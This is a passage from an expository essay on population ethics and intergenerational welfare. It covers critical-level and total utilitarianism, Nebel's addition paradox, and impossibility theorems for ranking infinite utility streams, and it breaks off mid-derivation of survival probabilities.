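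The zero of the utility scale is arbitrary when the population is fixed, but not when its size varies. Subtracting 2 from everyone's utility changes none of their choices between lotteries, but it lowers the total from 40 to 32 in A and from 50 to 30 in B, which reverses their order. A total utilitarian therefore has to say which lives have a utility of zero. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem*, assign zero to a neutral life, one that is as good for the person who lives it as a life without any experiences. The scale in the village example would not be suitable, because it assigned 0 to the worst life under consideration, so the birth of a miserable person could never lower the total.

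### Whether anyone can have a chance of not existing

Parfit also had doubts about the pool. We can imagine a different history in which we were never born, but he argued that we cannot suppose that we might never exist in the actual one. He concluded that we cannot ask what it would be rational to choose on that supposition.

Kavka had already suggested a way to avoid this problem. The chooser could act as a guardian for someone else who may never exist, much as people plan for descendants they may never have. Thomas thinks this is about right, but he prefers to drop the guardian, as he dropped the chooser for a fixed population. He asks how good a prospect is for an individual if it includes some chance that they never exist, and calls this the "risky existential question".

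People who think that existing can be better or worse for someone than not existing can assign a utility to non-existence. Combined with the veil of ignorance and expected utility theory, this leads to critical-level utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism is the special case in which non-existence is exactly as good as a neutral life.

Others hold that existence and non-existence are incomparable. Broome gave the best-known argument for this view. If it is better for a woman to exist than never to have existed, then it would have been worse for her never to have existed. But then there would have been no "her" for whom it could be worse. When risk is involved, the simplest version of this view is that a prospect in which someone is certain to exist is incomparable with any prospect in which they might not. Thomas shows that society can then compare two options only if they have the same expected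 number of people. Options A and B would be unranked, even if everyone in B were in torment. Almost every large policy affects how many people are born, so society could rank very few of them.

Thomas finds what he calls conditionalism the most intuitive answer. On this view, a prospect is exactly as good for someone as it would be given that they exist. The 40% chance of a life at 10 under option A is then worth 10, and the certainty of a life at 5 under option B is worth 5, so A ranks first. Using the pool therefore again means ranking options by average welfare, and it supports total utilitarianism only if non-existence has a value.

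When the number of people is uncertain, conditionalism differs from maximising the expected average. A member of the pool is more likely to exist if many people do, so outcomes with large populations have more influence. Suppose a policy has m possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, numbers of people n₁, …, nₘ and total utilities T₁, …, Tₘ. Its value is then

(p₁T₁ + … + pₘTₘ) / (p₁n₁ + … + pₘnₘ)

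or expected total utility divided by expected population. If a fair coin decides between one person with a utility of 10 and nine people with 5 each, expected average utility is 7.5, but this formula gives (5 + 22.5) / (0.5 + 4.5) = 5.5.

### From one possible person to the repugnant conclusion

Total utilitarianism has its own famous drawback, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. It implies that, however many people have wonderful lives, a large enough number of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. For example, 41 people with a utility of 1 each have a higher total than the four people in option A, who have 10 each.

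Most arguments for the repugnant conclusion compare populations of different sizes, or weigh some people's gains against other people's losses. Nebel (2019), in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, starts with a single possible person. A couple plans to conceive a child from one particular egg and one particular sperm, so only one person, Sally, could result. They can inject other material along with the sperm, and what it does depends on facts they do not know. They have three options:

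| | State 1 (probability p) | State 2 (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | Sally has a wonderful life | Sally never exists |
| Mixed | Sally has an even better life | Sally has a drab life with some pain |
| Safe | Sally has a drab, painless life | Sally has a drab, painless life |

All the lives in the table are worth living. According to the argument about Sally, Mixed is better for her than Risky, because it gives her a better life in state 1 and a life worth living in state 2, where she wouldn't exist under Risky. If p is small enough, Safe is better for her than Mixed, because it would be reckless to accept nearly certain pain for a one-in-a-googolplex chance of something wonderful. So if p is small enough, Safe is better for her than Risky, which means that a drab life for certain can be better for Sally than a tiny chance of a wonderful life and no life otherwise.

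A total utilitarian would expect this, and it is not repugnant. If non-existence is worth 0, a wonderful life 10 and a drab one 1, Safe is better whenever p is below one tenth. But Nebel shows that judging Safe better in such cases leads to the repugnant conclusion about populations. To keep the numbers small, suppose a guaranteed drab life is better for a person than a one-in-three chance of a wonderful life. Compare a world containing only Ann, whose life is wonderful, with one containing only Bob, Cat and Dan, whose lives are drab.

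1. It does not matter who has the one wonderful life. A world with only Bob, only Cat or only Dan in it would be exactly as good as the world with Ann.
2. A lottery that creates Bob, Cat or Dan, with equal chances and a wonderful life for whoever exists, is therefore as good as creating Ann for certain. Every possible result is equally good.
3. In this lottery, Bob, Cat and Dan each have a one-in-three chance of a wonderful life. A certain drab life is better for each of them, so it is better to create all three with drab lives than to hold the lottery.
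4. Three drab lives are therefore better than Ann's wonderful one.

The same reasoning works for any number k of wonderful lives. Suppose a lottery gives wonderful lives to k out of n possible people, where n is at least k/p. Each person's chance is k/n, which is no higher than p, so a guaranteed drab life is better for everyone. If p were one in a million, ten quadrillion drab lives would be better than ten billion wonderful ones.

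The principles about groups are quite weak. The ones that deal with risk apply only when everybody who exists is equally well off and everybody who might exist has the same chance of existing, so somebody who rejects Thomas's derivation of the veil because they care about fair lotteries or equal outcomes can still accept these principles. Nebel does not want to accept the repugnant conclusion, and suspects that the mistake is in the argument about Sally.

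### Ways out of the argument

Safe seems clearly better for Sally than Mixed. Parfit once suggested that no net benefit, however great, can make up for losing one of the best things in life. This view blocks the repugnant conclusion when applied to populations, but in Sally's case it implies that her parents should accept nearly certain pain on her behalf for an arbitrarily small chance of the best things.

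The other way to block the argument is to deny that Mixed is better for Sally than Risky. Someone could claim that a life worth living can still be worse for Sally than non-existence, because it falls below a personal critical level. Nebel doubts that this makes sense. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson have suggested finding the neutral level by imagining good and bad lives that get shorter and shorter, with utilities that approach zero as their length does. If the personal critical level were positive, shortening a life at that level would keep making it worse for Sally until its length reached zero, when it would suddenly be as good for her as the original life.

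A more promising view is that a drab life is neither better nor worse for Sally than non-existence, nor equally good. This removes the most obvious reason for preferring Mixed to Risky, which is that Mixed is better for her in one state and worse in none. If existence and non-existence are incomparable, that reasoning ranks some prospects in a circle. Suppose Sally has three possible prospects, P, Q and R, where a dash means that she never exists.

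| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 5 | – |
| Q | – | 10 | 5 |
| R | 5 | – | 10 |

Q is better for Sally than P in state 2 and not worse in any state. If that makes Q better than P overall, then by similar reasoning R is better than Q and P is better than R, which is a cycle. Anyone who accepts incomparability must therefore give up the rule that a prospect is better if it is better in some state and worse in none.

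They still have to explain when one risky prospect is better for Sally than another. Suppose the comparison requires that she be certain to exist under both. Then, late in a pregnancy with a 1% risk of miscarriage, her parents could not say that a life at 100 would be better for her than a life at −100. Requiring only that she exist in the same states under both prospects would allow this comparison, but it would still exclude others that should be allowed. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether she exists. Under one option, she lives at 100 if the coin lands heads and never exists if it lands tails. Under the other, she lives at −100 if it lands tails and never exists if it lands heads. The first option is surely better for her, although there is no state in which she would exist under both.

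Nebel uses this case against Broome's argument. Whichever way the coin lands, Sally either does not exist or would not have existed had her parents chosen the other option, yet one option is clearly better for her. Anyone who thinks existence and non-existence are incomparable therefore needs an argument other than Broome's, though the case does not prove that they are comparable.

Conditionalism handles the coin toss correctly, since it compares a life at 100 with a life at −100. It also blocks the argument about Sally, because it ranks Mixed below Risky. If she exists under Risky, her life is wonderful, whereas under Mixed it is almost certainly drab and somewhat painful. Nebel considers conditionalism more plausible than a personal critical level. But it leads to a version of Parfit's two hells for a single person. It implies that a 1% chance of a life at −100, with no life otherwise,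 is worse for a possible child than the certainty of a life at −99. Most parents would choose the first option, which gives a 99% chance that the child is never born.

Another option is to keep existence and non-existence incomparable for Sally and put the critical level in society's ranking instead. Broome takes this approach, as do Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson. With a critical level of 2, no number of lives at 1 can be better than a few wonderful lives. Enough lives at 2.01 still can be better, so the critical level has to be high enough that lives just above it do not seem drab. But raising it also means that adding people whose lives are worth living can make a population worse. With a critical level of 2, adding ten people with a utility of 1 lowers the value of a population by 10, while adding one person in misery at −5 lowers it by only 7. It would then be better to create the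 miserable person than the ten others, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Average utilitarianism also leads to it. Starting with the four people at 10 in option A, adding one person at −5 lowers the average to 7, while adding ten people at 5 lowers it to about 6.4.

### Filling the gaps with a critical level

If a person's expected utility is undefined whenever they might not exist, Harsanyi's aggregation theorem does not apply to policies that change who is born. Blackorby and colleagues extend it without giving anyone a utility for non-existence. They begin with "complete prospects", in which anyone who lives in one state lives in all of them. For complete prospects with the same population, axioms much like Harsanyi's lead to a ranking by the sum of people's expected utilities.

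To deal with the remaining prospects, they assume that there is a fixed critical level c, which is not negative, with the following property. Adding one person at level c in any one state, with everyone else unaffected, never changes how a prospect compares with others. Suppose person 1 has a utility of 10 in state 1 and 20 in state 2, and person 2 has a utility of 12 in state 1 and does not exist in state 2. Writing c in the empty place gives an equally good prospect in which both people exist in both states, and we can now calculate their expected utilities. Any prospect can be completed in this way. The resulting rule is to maximise

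W = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + … + pₘSₘ

where pₛ is the probability of state s, and Sₛ is the sum, over everyone alive in that state, of their utility minus c.

The assumption that a fixed critical level exists already contains much of this conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem that lets the critical level in each state depend on the utilities of the people alive there. They find that it can still depend on the number of people, but not on how well off they are.

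This refutes average utilitarianism only if critical levels are never negative, which Blackorby and colleagues assume in the last step of the proof. Average utilitarianism's critical level is the existing average, because adding a person with exactly average utility leaves the average unchanged. If everyone has a life worse than a neutral one, that level is negative, and adding someone who suffers slightly less than the others raises the average. Someone willing to prefer Parfit's larger hell can reject the assumption and keep average utilitarianism.

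### The premise that average utilitarians reject

A more recent theorem conflicts with average utilitarianism even when all lives are good. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber illustrate it with two prospects that depend on a fair coin. Ana exists only if the coin lands heads, while Ben is certain to exist.

| | Ana, heads | Ben, heads | Ana, tails | Ben, tails | Expected average | Expected total |
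|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 1 | – | 7 | 4 | 4.5 |
| G | 1 | 9 | – | 1 | 3 | 5.5 |

The choice between F and G makes no difference to Ana. Ben has an even chance of 1 or 7 under F, and an even chance of 1 or 9 under G, so G is better for him whatever his attitude to risk. Yet F has the higher expected average, because Ben gets his 7 under F when he is the only person alive, whereas his 9 under G is averaged with Ana's welfare.

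Gustafsson and colleagues turn the case for G into an axiom, Stochastic Dominance for Sure Individuals. It applies only if each person exists in the same states under both prospects, so it never compares existence with non-existence. People who might not exist must also have the same utilities under both. A prospect is then better if it improves the chances of someone who is certain to exist and worsens nobody's. This means that we can rearrange the states, in the same way for everyone who is certain to exist, so that no such person is worse off in any state and at least one is better off in some state.

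Their other main premise, Social Statewise Dominance, is that one prospect is better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some state. They also assume that any two outcomes without risk are comparable, that it does not matter which people have which utilities, that small changes in utility do not cause jumps in the ranking, and that in at least one case adding a person at some non-negative level is neither better nor worse. Unlike Harsanyi, they do not assume expected utility theory for individuals or society.

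The two dominance premises prevent bystanders from affecting a ranking. Suppose a stranger did affect it, so that distribution u is better than distribution v for some group if the stranger exists, but v is better than u if the stranger does not. Let a fair coin decide whether the stranger exists, and compare two policies. The tailored policy gives the group the better distribution in each case, which is u with the stranger and v without. The perverse policy gives the group the worse distribution in each case, which is v with the stranger and u without. By Social Statewise Dominance, the tailored policy is better. But both policies give every member of the group an even chance of their place in u or in v, and the stranger's prospects are the same under both, so the axiom about sure individuals makes the two policies equally good, which is a contradiction.

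Average utilitarianism is sensitive to bystanders in this way when the two options contain different numbers of people. If the ranking is independent of bystanders, an earlier theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson implies that the value of an outcome is a sum over people with a fixed critical level. Gustafsson and colleagues then extend the sum to risky prospects. They fill each gap with people at the critical level, who make no difference, so that everyone exists in every state. They then rearrange people's utilities until everything of value is in a single state, which makes adding across states the same operation as adding across people.

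The example of Ana and Ben shows that someone who maximises expected average utility must reject the axiom about sure individuals. They could defend F by pointing out that Ana and Ben are equal whenever both exist, but this is an egalitarian argument and has little to do with averages.

Conditionalists can also reply by agreeing that G is better. If value is expected total utility divided by expected population, F is worth 4.5/1.5 = 3 and G is worth 5.5/1.5, or about 3.7. But they then have to reject Social Statewise Dominance. Suppose one policy leads to one person at 10 if a coin lands heads and nine people at 5 if it lands tails, while another leads to nine people at 9 if it lands heads and one person at 4 if it lands tails. The first policy has the higher average whichever way the coin lands, but on the conditionalist formula it is worth 5.5 and the second is worth 8.5. A conditionalist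 who judges outcomes by their average would therefore choose the second policy while knowing that its outcome will be worse.

Those who think that existence and non-existence are incomparable may object to the assumption that any two outcomes without risk are comparable. Gustafsson and colleagues reply that without this assumption, we could not say that limiting climate change is better than letting temperatures rise a great deal, because different people would exist in the two cases. Broome-style critical levels are compatible with the assumption, since they let us compare populations without comparing life and non-existence for any individual.

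Despite its title, the paper leads to a family of rules, of which total utilitarianism is only one. The value of an outcome is the sum, over everyone who exists, of φ(u) − φ(c), where u is the person's utility, c is a fixed level of utility, and φ is an increasing function that is the same for everybody. The value of a prospect is the expected value of its outcomes. If φ rises more slowly at higher utilities, benefits to the worse off count for more. Expected total utilitarianism is the case where φ is a straight line and c is the utility of a neutral life, but the axioms leave both open. The choice of c determines how much each additional good life adds to the value of the future, and so how much it is worth giving up to prevent extinction.

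## Why equal chances fail for an infinite population

If people keep being born forever, nobody can have an equal chance of being each of them, because the chances in a lottery must add up to 1. Suppose the people who will ever live are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the chooser has the same chance p of being each one. If p is positive, the chances of being one of the first N people add up to Np, which is more than 1 once N exceeds 1/p. If p is 0, all the chances add up to 0.

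Unequal chances can add up to 1. For example, the chooser could have a 1/2 chance of being the first person, 1/4 of being the second, 1/8 of being the third and so on. But the first ten people would have over 99.9% of the total chance. However slowly the chances fall, some finite group has at least 99.9%, and the infinitely many others share what is left. Permutation equity excludes all these lotteries because it requires equal weights.

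### A relabelling that makes someone better off

The trouble also arises without lotteries. Suppose there is one person for every integer. Everyone numbered above 0 has a utility of 1, and everyone else has a utility of 0. Then person 0's utility rises to 1.

| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| After | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

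The second row is better for person 0 and worse for nobody, so by the Pareto principle it is an improvement. But we could also get the second row from the first by giving each person the utility of the person numbered one higher. The rows would then differ only in their labels, so a fully impartial judge would call them equally good.

This conflict cannot arise in a finite population, because relabelling people leaves total welfare unchanged, whereas a Pareto improvement raises it. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, trace the conflict to a 1995 paper by Luc Van Liedekerke.

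Permutation equity in Suppes's sense avoids the conflict because it concerns swaps between two people. Any finite series of swaps moves only finitely many people, whereas moving everyone along by one place moves infinitely many. The Pareto principle and permutation equity are therefore compatible, but they still conflict with other conditions that economists usually impose on a ranking.

### Koopmans, Diamond and the argument for discounting

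Economists usually describe an endless future as a stream (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), with one entry for each generation. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied utility functions for consumption over an infinite future. His postulates included continuity, sensitivity and stationarity, and he proved that they imply impatience for at least some broad classes of consumption programmes. He later obtained a sharper result, which Lauwers (2014) sets out in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*. It concerns complete and transitive rankings of all bounded consumption streams, and it has five conditions:

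- Continuity: sufficiently small changes, spread over any number of generations, cannot reverse a strict ranking.
- Sensitivity: in at least one case, a change to the first generation alone makes a stream better.
- Independence: how we rank alternatives for the first generation, for the first two, or for all generations after the first does not depend on what the other generations have.
- Stationarity: if two streams have the same first entry, deleting it and moving everything else forward by one place does not change their ranking.
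- Monotonicity: a stream that is at least as high for every generation is at least as good.

Any ranking that meets all five conditions orders streams by

D = (1 − α)[u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + …]

where α is strictly between 0 and 1. Roughly speaking, independence leads to a weighted sum, and stationarity makes each weight the same multiple α of the one before. If α were 1 or more, the sum for a constant positive stream would be infinite. None of the conditions mentions impatience, but together they require it.

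Lauwers uses a forest to show what this can lead to. Under one policy, n generations hold back and have a utility of 0.1 each, the next n cut at full capacity and have 1 each, and everyone after that has 0 because the forest is gone. Under the other, each generation cuts only what grows back and has 0.25. With q = αⁿ, the first policy is worth 0.1(1 − q) + q(1 − q), which reaches 0.3025 when q is 0.45, more than the 0.25 from keeping the forest forever. At a discount rate of 1.4% per generation, the better policy is therefore to destroy the forest after about 57 generations of restraint and 57 of plenty, and a lower rate only postpones the destruction.

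Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined the conflict with equal treatment more directly and presented a theorem he credited to Menahem Yaari. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, no complete and transitive ranking of all infinite utility streams can satisfy the Pareto principle, permutation equity and continuity together. Continuity here measures the distance between two streams by the largest difference in utility for any one generation.

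An example shows why equal chances fail for an infinite population. Suppose there is one person in each generation. One of them, Eve, has a utility of 0. The others are divided into groups so that group n has n members, with utilities 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. Now suppose Eve's utility is raised to 1, and the utilities of Eve and group 4 are then rearranged among them.

| | Eve | Members of group 4 |
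|---|---|---|
| Original stream | 0 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 |
| Eve raised to 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 |
| Eve raised, then utilities rearranged | 0.25 | 0.50, 0.75, 1, 1 |

By permutation equity, the second and third streams are equally good. Nobody's utility in the third stream differs from the original by more than 0.25. If we use group 1,000 instead, the largest difference is 0.001. So we can find streams as close as we like to the original that are as good as the stream with Eve at 1. Continuity then requires the original to be at least as good as that stream, but the Pareto principle implies that the original is worse.

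Diamond also considered a notion of continuity in which two streams are close if they nearly agree for a long initial stretch. Continuity in this sense already assumes little concern for the distant future. A stream with a 1 in generation n and 0 everywhere else gets closer to a stream of zeros as n grows, but permutation equity implies that it is as good as (1, 0, 0, …) for every n.

Kenneth Arrow called Koopmans's work "a crushing answer" to those who refuse to discount. Chichilnisky and colleagues call this Arrow's "strong argument", as distinct from his other complaint, that equal weights demand too much saving. They also point out that Koopmans had an individual consumer in mind, and gave that consumer an infinite future to avoid the complications of ageing and death. Diamond himself later argued that if such results did rule out treating generations equally, they should not decide whether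 to discount the welfare of future people.

The mathematics is the same for generations as for one long-lived consumer. But the theorems concern rankings of every possible stream, so they don't rule out a more limited ranking, such as the one Chichilnisky and colleagues obtain by including extinction. Continuity also has the weakest moral basis of the conditions, and someone who cares about equal treatment might drop it.

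### Rankings that nobody can write down

Even without requiring continuity, no numerical measure of social welfare can satisfy both permutation equity and the Pareto principle. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved this in 2003, using an argument that needs only two levels of utility, 0 and 1.

We can give each person a different fraction between 0 and 1 so that every fraction is used. For every real number r between 0 and 1, society r gives a utility of 1 to everyone whose fraction is below r, and 0 to everyone else. Raising one more person from 0 to 1 improves society r, so a numerical measure would have to give the improved society a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers.

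If s is greater than r, infinitely many people have fractions between r and s. Society s is therefore better than the improved society r, after a swap if necessary, so the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. Every real number would then need its own gap, and each gap would contain a different fraction. This is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

In 1980, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that complete and transitive rankings with both properties exist if they don't have to assign numbers to streams. He began with an incomplete rule, under which one stream is better than another if reordering finitely many of its terms makes it a Pareto improvement on the other. He then filled in the missing comparisons using a theorem that depends on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them.

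*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) showed that a construction of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose we draw two streams at random, choosing each generation's utility independently between 0 and 1. If a complete ranking satisfies permutation equity and places one stream above another whenever it is better for everyone, the probability that the first stream ranks at least as high as the second is undefined.

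To see why, suppose there were such a probability. Rearranging finitely many generations never changes the ranking, so by a standard law of probability, the chance that the first stream is better than the second must be 0 or 1. The second stream has the same chance of being better than the first. Both chances cannot be 1, so both must be 0, and the two streams would almost certainly be equally good. We could then find a set of equally good streams with a probability above one half and raise every generation slightly in each stream without changing the set's probability. Every raised stream would be better than every original, so the two sets could not overlap. But their probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

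Zame concludes that the axioms behind almost all of economics and classical analysis are not enough to prove that such a ranking exists, and that nobody could explicitly describe one. Lauwers reached a similar result by a different method. He argues that we should not use non-constructive mathematics to settle a moral question, which leaves a choice between incomplete rankings and weaker versions of Pareto or permutation equity.

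Zame also claimed that any such ranking would make almost all pairs of streams equally good. Greinecker and Nielsen show that this is false in a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*. They slightly change Svensson's construction to get a ranking in which two streams tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other, so in almost every random pair, one stream is strictly better. Zame's other results stand, and nobody could use such a ranking to choose a policy.

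### Chances of zero

The following three streams show what the usual repairs give up:

X = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

Y = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

Z = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

In X the odd-numbered people have good lives, and in Y the even-numbered people do. Z is the same as X except that person 1 does not have a good life, so X is better than Z by the Pareto principle. With α = 0.9, the discounted values are about 0.526 for X, 0.474 for Y and 0.426 for Z. Discounting ranks X above Y only because the good lives in X come earlier.

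The most direct way to keep the equal-chance lottery is to relax the definition of probability. The proof that no such lottery exists assumes that the chances of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the chance that one of them occurs. Finitely additive probabilities have to add up this way only for finitely many possibilities. The chooser can then have zero chance of being any particular person and still be certain to be someone.

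Giving everyone the same chance does not determine the chance of being odd-numbered, which could be 0.5 or 0.9. We can fix it at 0.5 by requiring that the chances stay the same when everyone moves along by one place. X, Y and Z then all have an expected utility of 0.5.

We cannot require the chances to stay the same under every relabelling of the population. If they did, and we divided the population into three infinite groups, each group would have a chance of 1/3. But some relabelling turns one of these groups into two of them combined, which have a chance of 2/3, so the chance would change after all.

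X and Z tie because person 1 has no weight. The first trillion people together would have no weight either, so a chooser with such a lottery would be indifferent to moving all of them from misery to bliss. The chooser can even be indifferent to a change that benefits everyone. For example, if person n has a utility of 1/n, only finitely many people are above any positive level, so the expected utility is 0, the same as if everyone had 0. Chichilnisky's "sustainable preferences" combine weight on the infinitely distant future with a discounted sum, so early generations count.

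McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas's 2019 version of Harsanyi's theorem does not determine which of these rules to use. Discounted sums are linear in people's utilities, as the theorem requires. Expected utility under a finitely additive lottery is also linear, although we could not calculate it by adding up individual contributions, which are all 0. Requiring every benefit to count excludes the finitely additive lottery but still allows discounting at any positive rate.

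### Averages, running totals and the order of counting

A more concrete approach is to average the utilities of the first n people and take the limit as n grows. The averages for X are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. Those for Y and Z also approach 1/2. As with the finitely additive lottery, person 1's utility makes no difference to the result.

The result also depends on the order in which we count people. If we count two odd-numbered people for every even-numbered one, in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, the average approaches 2/3 for X and 1/3 for Y, although nobody's utility has changed. Some averages never approach a single value. If one person has a utility of 1, the next two have 0, the next four have 1, the next eight have 0 and so on, the average keeps moving between about 2/3 and 1/3.

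Overtaking rules compare running totals instead. One stream is better than another if its total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. X is ahead of Z by 1 at every point, so these rules do count one person's loss. But X's lead over Y alternates between 1 and 0, so they do not rank X and Y.

Overtaking also depends on the order in which people are numbered. It ranks X above the stream (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) because X's running total is always ahead by 1 or 2. If the people with good lives in X exchange numbers with those who have good lives in the other stream, each stream becomes the other and the ranking is reversed. This may be acceptable when the numbers are dates, but it is hard to defend when they are arbitrary labels for people.

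Goodman and Lederman therefore replace permutation equity with permutation invariance. Relabelling everyone in the same way in two streams must not change how the streams compare, even if it moves infinitely many people. A stream need not be exactly as good as every relabelled version of itself, so permutation invariance is compatible with the Pareto principle. In the first example, person 0 can still count as better off.

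A complete ranking is then impossible, a result that Goodman and Lederman credit to the philosopher Amanda Askell. If X were better than Y, exchanging the odd and even people in both streams would make Y better than X. X and Y must therefore be equally good or unranked. The same is true of Z and Y, since we can exchange the people with good lives and leave person 1 alone. If the streams in each pair were equally good, X would be as good as Z, which violates the Pareto principle.

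Goodman and Lederman also determine which comparisons a ranking can still make. Two streams can be compared by subtracting the second from the first, person by person, and adding up the differences. The first stream is at least as good if the sum is the same in every order and not negative, or if it grows without limit in every order. They prove that when each stream contains only finitely many levels of utility, no ranking can make more comparisons than this if it satisfies the Pareto principle, permutation invariance and the condition that averaging two streams, person by person, with the same third stream preserves their ranking. Egalitarians may well reject the last condition, because averaging can remove inequalities from one stream and create them in another.

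This rule ranks X above Z but does not rank X against Y. More surprisingly, it does not rank a world where odd-numbered people have 100 and even-numbered people have 0 against a world where everyone has 1. Moving from the second world to the first, infinitely many people gain 99 and infinitely many lose 1. If we count 100 losers for each winner, the running total falls without limit.

### Infinite totals and infinitesimal chances

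In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) uses a number system called the hyperreals, which includes infinite numbers and infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than any ordinary fraction). Each hyperreal is represented by an infinite sequence of ordinary numbers. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. The value of a utility stream is the hyperreal represented by its running totals. The stream (1, 1, 1, …) has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, so it is worth ω. Similarly, (2, 2, 2, …) is worth 2ω, and (0, 1, 1, …) is worth ω − 1.

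Dividing the total by ω gives an average, so (0, 1, 1, …) has an average of 1 − 1/ω. We can also read 1/ω as an infinitesimal chance of being each person. This restores something close to the equal-chance lottery, in which each person's utility counts and the chances add up to 1.

Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree at a "large" set of positions. An ultrafilter consistently specifies which sets are large. Any set that omits only finitely many positions is large, and for every set, either it or its complement is large. The running totals of X are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, …, and those of Y are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …. If the odd positions form a large set, X is worth exactly 1 more than Y. If the even positions do, X and Y are equally good. In either case, Z is worth exactly 1 less than X.

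The definition of the hyperreals leaves the choice of ultrafilter open. Ord prefers to assert only what is true under every ultrafilter, which ranks streams exactly as an overtaking rule does. Choosing one ultrafilter would give a complete ranking, but it requires the axiom of choice, as Zame's theorem leads us to expect. Unlike overtaking, the hyperreals also measure how much better one stream is than another, which matters when we compare risky prospects.

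| Method | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting, α = 0.9 | X better by about 0.053 | X better by 0.1 |
| Finitely additive lottery, unchanged by moving everyone one place | Equal | Equal |
| Limit of averages | Equal | Equal |
| Overtaking | Unranked | X better |
| Sum of differences in any order | Unranked | X better |
| Hyperreal sum | Equal, or X better by 1 | X better by 1 |

Hyperreal sums depend on the order of counting too. Putting a 0 at the start of (1, 2, 3, …) gives (0, 1, 2, 3, …), which is worth ω less, although it looks like the same stream after a delay. Ord replies that the Pareto principle requires this result, because taking one unit away from everyone in the original stream gives the same numbers. He also admits that he has no principled reason yet to stop the sum at ω instead of another infinite number, and he does not see how to apply the method to an unordered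 set of people.

### People, times, and people at times

Philosophers use the term "locations of value" for the things whose utilities we compare or add, such as whole lives or moments. In a finite world, it usually makes no difference to the total which of these we add up, but in an infinite world it can. *Infinite Utility* (Jonsson 2021) gives a version of an example by James Cain in which every life has a bad first half and a better second half.

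| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | … | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −2 | 4 | | | | 2 |
| Person 2 | | −8 | 16 | | | 8 |
| Person 3 | | | −32 | 64 | | 32 |
| … | | | | | … | … |
| Everyone alive | −2 | −4 | −16 | −64 | … | |

In a second world, the same people have a utility of 0 throughout. Everyone is better off in the first world, but every period is worse there. The Pareto principle therefore ranks the first world higher if the locations are people, and the second higher if they are times. The chooser in the original position becomes a person and lives a whole life, which is a reason to treat people as the locations. Jonsson also finds it decisive that every life in the first world is worth living.

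But people are poor locations for comparing long futures, because a policy can change who is born. Suppose that conserving a resource gives one person in each generation a utility of 2, while depleting it gives the first two generations 3 and all later ones 1. If nobody lives in both futures, we cannot compare anyone's utility across them. Jonsson argues that rules that compare futures person by person then leave the two unranked, even though conservation is better for all but two generations.

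Jonsson proposes a third kind of location, people at times, such as "whoever is born in the fifth generation". This description refers to different people in different futures, but we can compare their utilities as if they were one person. He bases the idea on Parfit's No Difference View, on which it makes no moral difference whether a choice affects the same people or also changes who exists. Subtracting the utilities under depletion from those under conservation gives (−1, −1, 1, 1, 1, …). The running total stays positive from the fifth generation on, so conservation is better.

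This causes a problem when the same people do exist in both futures. In the example with a person for every whole number, suppose the numbers are dates of birth. If everyone is born one date earlier and has the same utility as before, no one is better or worse off. But the person now born at date 0 has a utility of 1, while the person originally born at that date had 0, so the Pareto principle for people at times implies that the world has improved.

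Ordering people by birth date also works only if each generation is finite. As Goodman and Lederman observe, infinitely many people in one generation have no natural order. Chichilnisky and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each generation is finite and labelling everyone by date of birth and position within the generation.

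## Equal chances given that one's generation exists

The streams in the last section contain infinitely many people who are all certain to live. If humanity can die out, generations in the distant future will probably never exist. Chichilnisky and colleagues therefore repair the equal-chance lottery by making the chance of becoming a person proportional to the probability that the person's generation will exist. If those probabilities fall fast enough, the chances can add up to 1 even though there are infinitely many possible people.

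The idea that extinction is a reason to give later generations less weight is much older. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that the date of someone's life cannot affect the value of their happiness, but he made an exception for our greater uncertainty about whether later people will exist. In 1967 the economist James Mirrlees accepted a discount rate "to allow for the likelihood of extinction". *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) describes this as apparently the first clear statement of the rule.

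Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal connected the rule to the original position in chapter 9 of *Economic Theory and Exhaustible Resources* (1979). They gave each person the same chance of selection, conditional on that person's generation existing. According to Chichilnisky and colleagues, Dasgupta and Heal assumed that everyone lives for one period and that all generations are the same size. The 2020 paper allows generations of different sizes, and then lets the sizes depend on policy.

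### The chance that a generation comes to exist

Let n(t) be the number of people in generation t, which is always finite. The survival probability s(t) is the probability, seen from now, that extinction has not occurred by date t, so that generation t exists. The hazard rate h(t) is the probability of extinction at date t, given survival up to then:

h(t) = 1 − s(t)/s(t − 1), where s(0) = 1.

Each survival probability is therefore 1 − h(t) times the one before, which gives

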